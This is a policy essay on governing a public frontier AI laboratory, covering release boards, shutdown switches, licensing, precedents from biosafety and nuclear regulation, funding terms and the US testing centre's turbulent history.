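*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes giving the leaders of every founding state access to switches that shut down the data centres. Publishing a model's weights would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding states. Making it harder to release a model than to stop one is sensible, but a government could also use its switch to win an unrelated argument. A government's halt should therefore expire after a day or two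 unless others support it.

### Licences and access

Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to publish its safest models, license the weights of riskier ones and run the most dangerous itself. Companies would pay for licences by funding research programmes. They could then build products on the model or adapt it for customers, so the laboratory would not have to do so itself. Running a model as a service would require a new product team, but it might earn more than the research programmes cost, and the member states could share the surplus.

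Under this arrangement, a laboratory earns nothing from a model it rates as safe, earns licence money from one it rates as risky, and may earn the most from one it rates as extremely dangerous. A laboratory short of money would have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and one committed to open science would have a reason to play it down. The rating should therefore come from someone who is responsible for neither the budget nor the publication record.

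A licence also needs terms that the laboratory can enforce. It should run for a fixed period, name the machines that may hold the weights, forbid passing them on and allow surprise inspections. The laboratory can alter each licensee's copy slightly so that it can trace a leaked file to the licensee. That would help a court assign blame, but it would not reverse the leak.

Member states will expect access to the laboratory's models too. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, treat assured access as a reason for governments to join. This access is safest if it is limited to sending requests to a model that the laboratory runs, because any member with a right to the weights could leak them.

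Funders sometimes decide on publication before there is a model to test. When the European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, it announced that the winning model would be open source, and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reported the open release as settled. The promise probably does little harm if better open models exist when this one is released. A safer promise would have been to publish the weights unless the model crossed a danger threshold agreed beforehand.

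### The blueprint's two expert boards

The CFG blueprint would give the member states two independent expert boards, because politicians cannot judge a training plan by themselves and should not have to rely on the director's staff.

The Mission Alignment Board would monitor the laboratory's long-term direction. It would audit strategic matters, publish parts of the audits without interference from management, and advise on the first research programmes. It would also draft a plan for changing the laboratory's governance if certain events occurred, such as a release so consequential that it needed extra oversight. Members would leave at different times and propose their own successors, subject to the member states' approval.

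The Scaling and Deployment Board would recommend whether to scale up or distribute particular models. The member states would appoint specialists to the board, and the executive director could not give them orders. The board would also help the management write the laboratory's safety and security rules, and it would audit compliance with them.

Both boards would advise, but neither could stop a release, because the member states would take the final decision on significant scaling and distribution. This arrangement has a good democratic justification, since voters can remove a government but not a panel of specialists. AI specialists also disagree so much about the risks that the choice of board members could decide the outcome.

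The boards have weaknesses even as advisory bodies. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the safety rules, share responsibility for daily compliance with the director of security, and then audit the result, so it would partly be checking its own work. The executive director would have to approve the plan for changing the laboratory's governance, and could therefore block new limits on their own power. Petropoulos and colleagues also promise partial publication only for the Mission Alignment Board's audits, although the public would most want to see the advice on releasing a model. The founders could fix these problems by letting management write the safety rules, leaving the audits to the Scaling and Deployment Board, removing the executive director's veto, and publishing the release advice after a short delay.

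### Lessons from the highest-containment laboratories

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) takes Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment facilities where biologists study Ebola and similar viruses, as a precedent for how an international AI laboratory could operate and make decisions. It compares the international laboratory with a one-country "AGI Manhattan Project" and includes plans for protecting secrets and for responding if the research uncovers a global threat. An earlier Canadian proposal with the same lead author, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues), would allow very high-risk AI work only inside a joint laboratory, under a political council and a scientific commission.

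The most useful thing to copy from American pathogen research is its outside regulator. IAPS's *Catching bugs* describes how laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which can suspend or revoke their registration. The programme can do this even to the government's own laboratories. In July 2019 it stopped such work at the army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, partly because of failures in treating waste water, and the institute did not resume full operations until March 2020. The health and agriculture agencies that run the programme have their own laboratories, so each leads inspections of the other's.

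Biologists match containment to the risk and choose stricter safeguards when they lack data. *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, an essay on the main American biosafety manual, finds it unclear how an AI laboratory would apply this caution without blocking research on lesser-known models. Unlike virologists, who generally know which virus they are working with, AI researchers learn what a model can do by building it.

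The comparison with Biosafety Level 4 laboratories is least helpful for decisions on release, because those laboratories are designed never to let their most dangerous material out, while a public AI laboratory usually exists to distribute what it makes. The rules for Level 4 laboratories are also stronger on how to do an experiment than on whether to do it. Global BioLabs (2023) found that only one of the 27 countries with Level 4 laboratories had comprehensive legislation on research that others could misuse.

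The effect of a halt also depends on whether other laboratories can continue the work. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* and Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* both assume that nobody else may do the most dangerous work, so a halt would stop it everywhere. If EFAI stopped training a model, the leading companies would carry on, so its boards can keep EFAI itself from causing harm but cannot slow the field down.

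### When the builder is also the judge

A body that builds models and also decides whether they are safe has a conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict for 20 years. It already made nuclear weapons and owned the national laboratories, and in 1954 Congress told it both to encourage private nuclear power and to decide whether reactors were safe enough to license.

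In June 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission's outside experts warned that there was too little information to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit would not endanger the public. The commission withheld their report and issued a construction permit in August. In 1957 Congress required the experts to review every power reactor and publish their findings, but the commission could still reject their advice. The reactor, Fermi 1, partly melted in 1966 without harming the public. The accident shows how little protection secret advice gives, but it does not prove that the experts' specific doubts were right, because the cause was a loose piece of metal that had blocked the coolant.

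By the early 1970s, funding had worsened the conflict of interest at the US Atomic Energy Commission, because the official in charge of developing new reactors also controlled much of the money for reactor safety research, and he favoured the new designs. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons.

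A presidential inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that, even after the split, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had kept some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy still regulated the safety of the weapons plants it ran. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee those plants. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations but can reject them, whereas the commission's decisions are binding.

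A public AI laboratory resembles the weapons plants more than the power industry, because it would be judging its own work and not a company's. The comparison with nuclear power fails in other ways too:

- Reactor designers can estimate the chance of a meltdown, and American designs must keep the expected frequency of a large one below once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for a new AI model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers apply different standards for acceptable risk and that safety cases are at an early stage.
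- An inspector can shut down a reactor after it has opened, but nobody can shut down published weights.
- The Atomic Energy Commission was large enough to divide. If a laboratory with 200 researchers split in two, neither half might have enough people who understood the models.

A small laboratory that builds models would do better to have an outside body evaluate them than to do it itself. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could test a model before release, as long as the laboratory neither paid for the work nor chose which results to publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks the most safety-critical software.

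Europe has a similar conflict of interest at the level of the Commission, which supports EFAI and, through its AI Office, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If EFAI published a model that fell under those rules, the Commission would be judging a project it had promoted. A public report by testers from outside the EU would make a lenient decision harder to hide.

### A dangerous result two days before release

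Suppose a public laboratory is two days from publishing a model's weights when a tester who has removed the safeguards finds that the model breaks into the control software of a water-treatment plant in 6 of 20 attempts. The laboratory had set 10 per cent as the highest acceptable success rate. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would succeed six or more times in only about 1 per cent of such tests. But the test may have been too easy, and repeating it properly would take ten days.

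In a laboratory where the director decides alone, the director hears the news on Tuesday evening and can cancel the release within minutes. But ministers are coming to the launch, and the director could instead decide that the test was unreliable and go ahead, and few people would know. If someone later used the model to attack a water plant, the director would be responsible, but the evidence might be a few emails, and the member states could truthfully say that nobody had told them.

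If there is an advisory board, the tester's report goes to the board and the director at the same time. The board members talk by video on Wednesday morning and recommend waiting for the second test. Under the CFG blueprint, the member states have the final say, but they approved the release weeks ago. If their meetings need ten days' notice, as CERN's extraordinary sessions normally do, they will not meet before Thursday. The choice then falls to the director again, unless the statutes cancel an approval when new evidence appears. A director who overrules the board should have to give written reasons before the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publicly record the name of anyone who overrides a warning.

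If the board's decisions are binding, the result suspends permission to publish as soon as the tester records it, whether or not the director agrees. The board meets by Thursday to confirm the suspension, and the laboratory repeats the test. If the second test clears the model, the board votes a few days later. If the test confirms the danger, the laboratory can retrain the model, license it under strict conditions or run it as a service.

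| | Director alone | Advisory board | Binding board |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the release stops | Tuesday evening, if the director chooses | Wednesday, if the director accepts the advice | Tuesday noon, automatically |
| Delay if the model is safe after all | None, or about 10 days | None, or about 11 days | About 14 days |
| Who answers for the result | The director, perhaps with little on record | The director, or the member states if they overrule the advice | The board, and the director for the quality of the evidence |

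A board whose decisions are binding will tend to refuse too often, because people will blame its members for a disaster but rarely for a useful model that came out late. It should therefore have to publish its reasons for refusing as well as for approving.

Expert advice is probably enough for decisions that the laboratory can reverse. Publishing weights cannot be reversed, so it deserves a stronger check. The founders could let the expert board block publication unless a large majority of the member states overruled it in public and gave their reasons. This would keep the final decision under democratic control and put on record that the governments knew of the board's objection.

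### Thresholds and deadlines

One objection to adding boards is that they will bring back the layers of approval that slowed the American national laboratories. If the training, internal-use and publication reviews in the first table ran one after another and each took its full time, they would delay every model by 49 days. A public laboratory has fewer customers to lose than a company, but this delay would still make it fall behind.

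If the thresholds are clear, most models don't need to go to the board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a rule at G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. If a G42 model does worse on the relevant tests than an outside model that is definitely below the danger threshold, the company presumes its own model is below it too. This rule suits a laboratory behind the frontier, and most of EFAI's early models could probably pass this way. The comparison has to use tests of the particular danger, because a small model trained on biology could do badly on general tests and still be hazardous.

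G42 has also committed to restricting a model's use if it cannot make that use safe enough, and to pausing development if it cannot protect the model well enough. But all four members of its governance board are the company's own officials, and the same assessment gives G42 no credit for naming a person responsible for each risk.

Deadlines prevent a board from delaying a decision by not responding, provided the founders specify what happens when it misses one. The laboratory could go ahead with a reversible step, such as a trial with a few outside users. It should not go ahead with publication, and that decision should pass to the member states. The board can also save time by studying a training plan while engineers prepare the chips, and by reading test results as they come in, which might reduce the 49 days to a week or two. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the rate CFG cites, a two-week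 delay makes it about 5 per cent more expensive to match the frontier.

A laboratory can still build models faster than anyone can check them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long its independent review took, and to commit in advance to what must be finished before the next step. If a laboratory trains a model every three months and each review takes four, after a year it will have four models but only two finished reviews. It then needs more reviewers or fewer models, since a shorter review deadline would only make the reviews worse.

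Thresholds also require judgement, because somebody has to define the dangerous ability, design the test and decide whether the result counts. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely. Setting a deadline for the decision would not supply the missing evidence.

Powers also weaken if nobody uses them. The Swiss financial regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and used much of it, but it had not used its strongest measures by the time the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". A laboratory can test its ability to stop by halting a real training run once a year without warning the team. For EFAI, a one-hour drill would use at most 11,400 GPU hours and show the founders whether the duty officer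 can be reached in the middle of the night.

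## Funding terms, private partners and changes of government

A funder that can withhold the next payment can influence decisions that a laboratory's statutes leave to other people, as the Alan Turing Institute learned from a minister's letter. The statutes can let an expert board block a release, for example, but they cannot guarantee that anyone will pay the board's staff next year. The funder's influence depends on how long the money lasts, what form it takes, what conditions come with it and how easily the funder can leave.

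### Funding terms

An annual budget gives a parliament a regular chance to correct a failing body, but it makes planning difficult. American federal officials generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet provided. A federal body with one year's funding will therefore struggle to sign a three-year lease for chips, even though cloud companies charge much less per hour for long commitments.

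A multi-year grant solves this problem but ties the funder to a plan that may turn out badly. A rolling budget is a good compromise. The parliament guarantees three years of funding and adds another year each time it approves the laboratory's progress. If it refuses, the laboratory still has two years to finish its experiments, and its staff have time to find other jobs.

Cash is more useful than computing time because it can also pay salaries. A promise of GPU hours may also lose value as chips improve. If the newest chips are four times as fast as the ones the states provide, EFAI's 100 million hours a year will provide only as much computation as 25 million hours on the new chips. The states should therefore specify the type of chip or the amount of computation, and update the promise as they replace their machines.

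Some funding conditions, such as audited accounts or a duty to publish results, are easy to check without interfering in the research. A condition that the laboratory must "support government priorities" is much more intrusive, because a minister can decide later what it means.

Withdrawal terms matter most when one funder provides a large share. If a state that pays 30 per cent of the costs can leave at the end of any year, the director has to keep that state happy. Requiring two years' notice would weaken that state's leverage. The laboratory will also have to compete for domestic research funding. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that total US federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 despite the new money for AI. Scientists in other fields may reasonably ask why an AI laboratory should be spared the cuts.

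### The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST, the federal standards agency. The institute tested advanced models and wrote guidance on making them safer. It had no legal power to make companies share their models, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models from both companies.

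In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He associated the earlier approach with censorship. The centre would still test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. That September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. This finding suited the administration and was also useful to anyone choosing a model.

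The centre became less stable in 2026. In April, the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

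In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported in November that staff were already reporting to the White House informally.

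By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump wants Americans to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter's wording during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights.

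In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would put the centre into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but he withdrew that proposal and another to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

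Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, the full $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for compute.

Some observers think working closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre already has a role in the administration's arrangements for testing models before release, so it may have become more important even as it has published less. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress its findings to please the technology industry.

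An elected government should be able to change what a testing centre works on, but letting it decide whether anyone sees the results is much harder to justify. A statute could let ministers set the centre's tasks while requiring the centre to publish its findings within a fixed time, leaving out details that would help attackers. The present bill would be a good place for this rule, because establishing the centre in law does little for its independence if officials can still keep its reports secret.

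### The case for an endowment

Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, drew a more radical conclusion from the 2025 renaming. He considers new government bodies in this field too politically fragile for long-term research, and wants AI companies to give $250 million to a new, independent institute with about 14 resident scholars. Wallsten heads the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank.

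The institute would study how companies and states compete in AI and which rules change their behaviour. Wallsten compares it to RAND in the 1950s, whose researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence. The institute would not build or test models, so it would not be a public frontier AI body, but its funding is designed to prevent the kind of pressure that such bodies face.

The companies would put the $250 million into an irrevocable trust, and the returns would pay for the institute. The institute would spend about $12 million a year, or 4.8 per cent of the fund. The fund could last indefinitely if its investments earned that much above inflation. Donors would have no board seats, no vetoes and no right to take their money back. The trustees' terms would be staggered, and the conflict-of-interest rules would be public.

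Wallsten also wants the institute to be far from Washington and Brussels, as RAND was in Santa Monica, because people who work in a capital are under pressure to cultivate its politicians. But distance protects an institute less than an endowment does. NIST's headquarters are about 25 miles from the White House, and the administration increased its control over the testing centre by changing whom the officials reported to. A testing body also needs to meet ministers when it finds something dangerous.

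His evidence that government bodies are fragile is mixed. He counts the renaming of the British AI Safety Institute as a similar failure, but an October 2026 package included another £120 million for that institute, according to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Bodies outside government can be fragile too. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks from AI, in April 2024. As Wallsten notes, the institute had not run out of money. Its faculty had stopped it from raising funds in 2020 and later declined to renew staff contracts.

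An endowment is affordable only for a small body. The table applies Wallsten's 4.8 per cent to several others.

| Body | Yearly spending | Endowment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wallsten's institute | $12 million | $250 million |
| US testing centre | $10 million | About $210 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | About £1.4 billion |
| EFAI, if it spends €1 billion over five years | €200 million | About €4.2 billion |
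| CFG's proposed laboratory | About €11.7 billion | About €243 billion |

A government could endow a body that tests AI models, but nobody will put €243 billion into a trust for a laboratory that builds them. Such a laboratory could get some of the same protection if its funders paid several years' money into a trust at the start and let the laboratory spend all of it. The funders would then have no instalments to withhold until the fund ran low.

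The main objection to an irrevocable endowment is that voters cannot correct a body that no government can redirect. Wallsten concedes that RAND had enormous influence without democratic oversight, and that its faith in rational behaviour contributed to disastrous mistakes in Vietnam. He suggests that outsiders with no stake in his institute review it, and that its founders redesign or close it if it has not influenced a single decision after five years.

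The objection is fairly weak for an institute that only gives advice, since governments can ignore the advice. It is much stronger for a laboratory that holds dangerous models, because a mistake by its trustees could harm people who had no say in appointing them. An endowment should therefore protect the laboratory from budget cuts but not exempt it from safety law or outside inspection. ARIA's ten-year protection from closure is a reasonable compromise, because it binds ministers but Parliament can still repeal it.

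An endowment also gives lasting power to whoever appoints the first trustees. Wallsten himself cites research showing that political influence over an institution is strongest at its creation. If AI companies funded the endowment and chose the trustees, they could pick people who share their views and would then not need to threaten anyone. National science academies or another body without a commercial interest should appoint the first trustees.

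### What private partners may ask for

A company may support a public laboratory for its reputation or because it needs the research, but it will often want something more specific in return.

| Request | Risk to the laboratory | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| A seat on the board | The partner steers research towards its own products or learns about its rivals' plans | Partners advise but do not vote |
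| Early access to results | Other companies, whose taxes also pay for the work, start later | Partners and the public get results on the same day |
| Equipment sales | The laboratory buys slower or more expensive machines | A partner that bids has no part in writing the requirements |
| An exclusive licence | The public pays for a private monopoly | Licences are open to all, or the partner pays the market price |
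| Payment in instalments | The partner threatens to stop paying | Partners pay in advance or give long notice |

EU law already imposes some of these limits. When a publicly funded research organisation works with a company, state aid rules generally require it to avoid giving that company a hidden subsidy. It can do so by publishing the results, dividing patent rights according to what each side contributed, or charging a market price for those rights. Purchasing law requires public buyers to ensure that a bidder who helped prepare a tender gains no unfair advantage, and they can exclude that bidder if nothing else works. If purchasing law applies to EFAI, these rules would cover any bid from its partner AMD.

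The law does little about informal influence. A director who hopes for another donation may avoid research that would embarrass the donor, even if the donor never asks. Wallsten thinks this happens to most bodies that depend on the goodwill of the companies they study. His example is the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely funded. It created a useful database of AI incidents, but he thinks it mostly produces guidance its funders can agree on.

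Companies can still be useful without having control. At the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre in New Mexico, companies pay for access to the scientists' ideas, but explicit rules stop them from directing the research. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) was written by experts who consulted people from industry but gave them no vote or veto and were free to ignore their comments. The experts took no company money, so they risked little by disagreeing with industry. A laboratory with €800 million in private pledges would find it harder to disagree.

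### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for new biological threats and try to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, all of it in kind. Stan reports that OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its models through its biodefence programme. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

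Google DeepMind will join research projects and may also provide models. The laboratory will be an independent non-profit. The announcement did not name a director, a site or a starting date, or specify how many years the £100 million has to last.

The laboratory can use model credits only to send requests to the donor company's models. It cannot use them to pay a biologist or buy a freezer, and it will not own the models' weights. The company sets the price of each request, so it also determines how much research £100 million in credits will buy. Providing the service probably costs the company less than the credits' stated value, especially if it uses chips that would otherwise stand idle.

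Even so, credits suit this laboratory fairly well. It needs strong models but has no reason to spend public money on building one, and with two suppliers it can compare results or switch if one becomes unhelpful. EFAI has the reverse arrangement, in which companies promise cash and governments provide most of the compute. This gives EFAI more control over its machines, which it needs to build models, but it depends more on private partners to pay its staff.

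The British laboratory could also lose access for reasons that neither it nor the companies control, as the AI Security Institute did for 17 days in September. A laboratory tracking an outbreak could not wait that long. It should keep a good model with public weights on its own computers, even if that model is less capable than the ones it normally uses.

The contracts should measure the credits in computation as well as in pounds, let the laboratory use them on newer models, and require companies to give notice before withdrawing. They should also allow the laboratory to publish unfavourable findings about a donor's model. Britain's medicines regulator will work with the laboratory on rules for drugs designed by AI, and the companies supplying the models may have a commercial interest in those rules. Their staff can explain how the models work but should not help write the regulator's advice.

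### Is a public laboratory too small to matter?

CFG asked for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years and, as Wallsten notes, envisaged 3,000 staff. At €150,000 per employee a year, EFAI's first €1 billion would pay for that many staff for little more than two years, with nothing left for equipment.

Companies spend far more. In February 2026 Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind, said it expected to invest $175 billion to $185 billion that year, mainly in data centres and their equipment. At that rate it would spend EFAI's first billion euros in less than three days and CFG's €35 billion in under three months.

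These figures exaggerate the gap, because Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine and serve cloud customers. Research spending is a fairer comparison. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. If a GPU hour is worth €2, EFAI's compute will be worth €200 million a year, so OpenAI spent more than 20 times that amount two years before EFAI's launch. Most of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments and other work rather than final training runs for released models. A public laboratory that budgets only for one big training run will therefore have too little compute for the experiments needed to do that run well.

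Critics of public laboratories conclude that they would stay generations behind the companies. A simple model gives a rough idea of the gap. If the leader's budget is *k* times the laboratory's and the cost of a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year, as CFG says, the laboratory can afford what the leader could afford

years behind = ln *k* ÷ ln 3.5

years ago. For *k* = 20, that is about 2.4 years. If the laboratory's budget stays the same, it falls another year behind every year.

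This estimate is too pessimistic, because better methods make it cheaper to match older models. If they cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, and the laboratory can use all of them, the leader's effective resources grow 3.5 × 3 = 10.5-fold a year. The gap is then ln 20 ÷ ln 10.5, or about 1.3 years. On a fixed budget, it still widens by roughly six months a year, because the laboratory benefits from better methods but not from higher spending. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so the real gap probably lies between the two estimates. New models appear every few months, so even a gap of 1.3 years amounts to several generations.

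EFAI's founders reply in the Élysée's announcement that EFAI will do research that investors and universities cannot support alone, rather than compete to build the same kind of model.

Public money has successfully supported neglected AI research before. In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation with government funding, began backing a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton that worked on neural networks, then an unfashionable subject. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network they had trained on two graphics cards, which persuaded much of the field to adopt their approach. This is one success chosen with hindsight, though. Google bought the three researchers' company the following year. Although Canada had helped to find the method, American companies had the money to develop it on a large scale.

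EFAI's early priorities do not look especially neglected. Every leading company works on AI agents and reinforcement learning. World models also have private funding, including at the company Yann LeCun started in Paris after leaving Meta. The founders' argument would be stronger for work with less commercial appeal, such as mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour or tools for testing other developers' models.

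If the critics are right about the gap, the founders should stop promising a world-leading model. They could still give Europe a dependable model that hospitals and ministries could run themselves if a foreign supplier cut them off. A model two years behind the best might be good enough for that. The laboratory would need to spend its money on reliability, support and regular updates, and it could save a good deal by starting from existing models with public weights.

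If the founders are right that a different approach could succeed, EFAI should look for methods that companies have missed and accept that most attempts will fail. Its funders should not judge it by how its models rank against the companies' best. They also need a plan for what to do if a method works, because an idea that works on 1,000 chips may need 100,000 to compete. On its present budget, EFAI would have to hand such a method to a company, quite possibly an American one. The member states could agree now on what test result would trigger a vote on more money, so that they do not start negotiating only after a competitor has read about the method.
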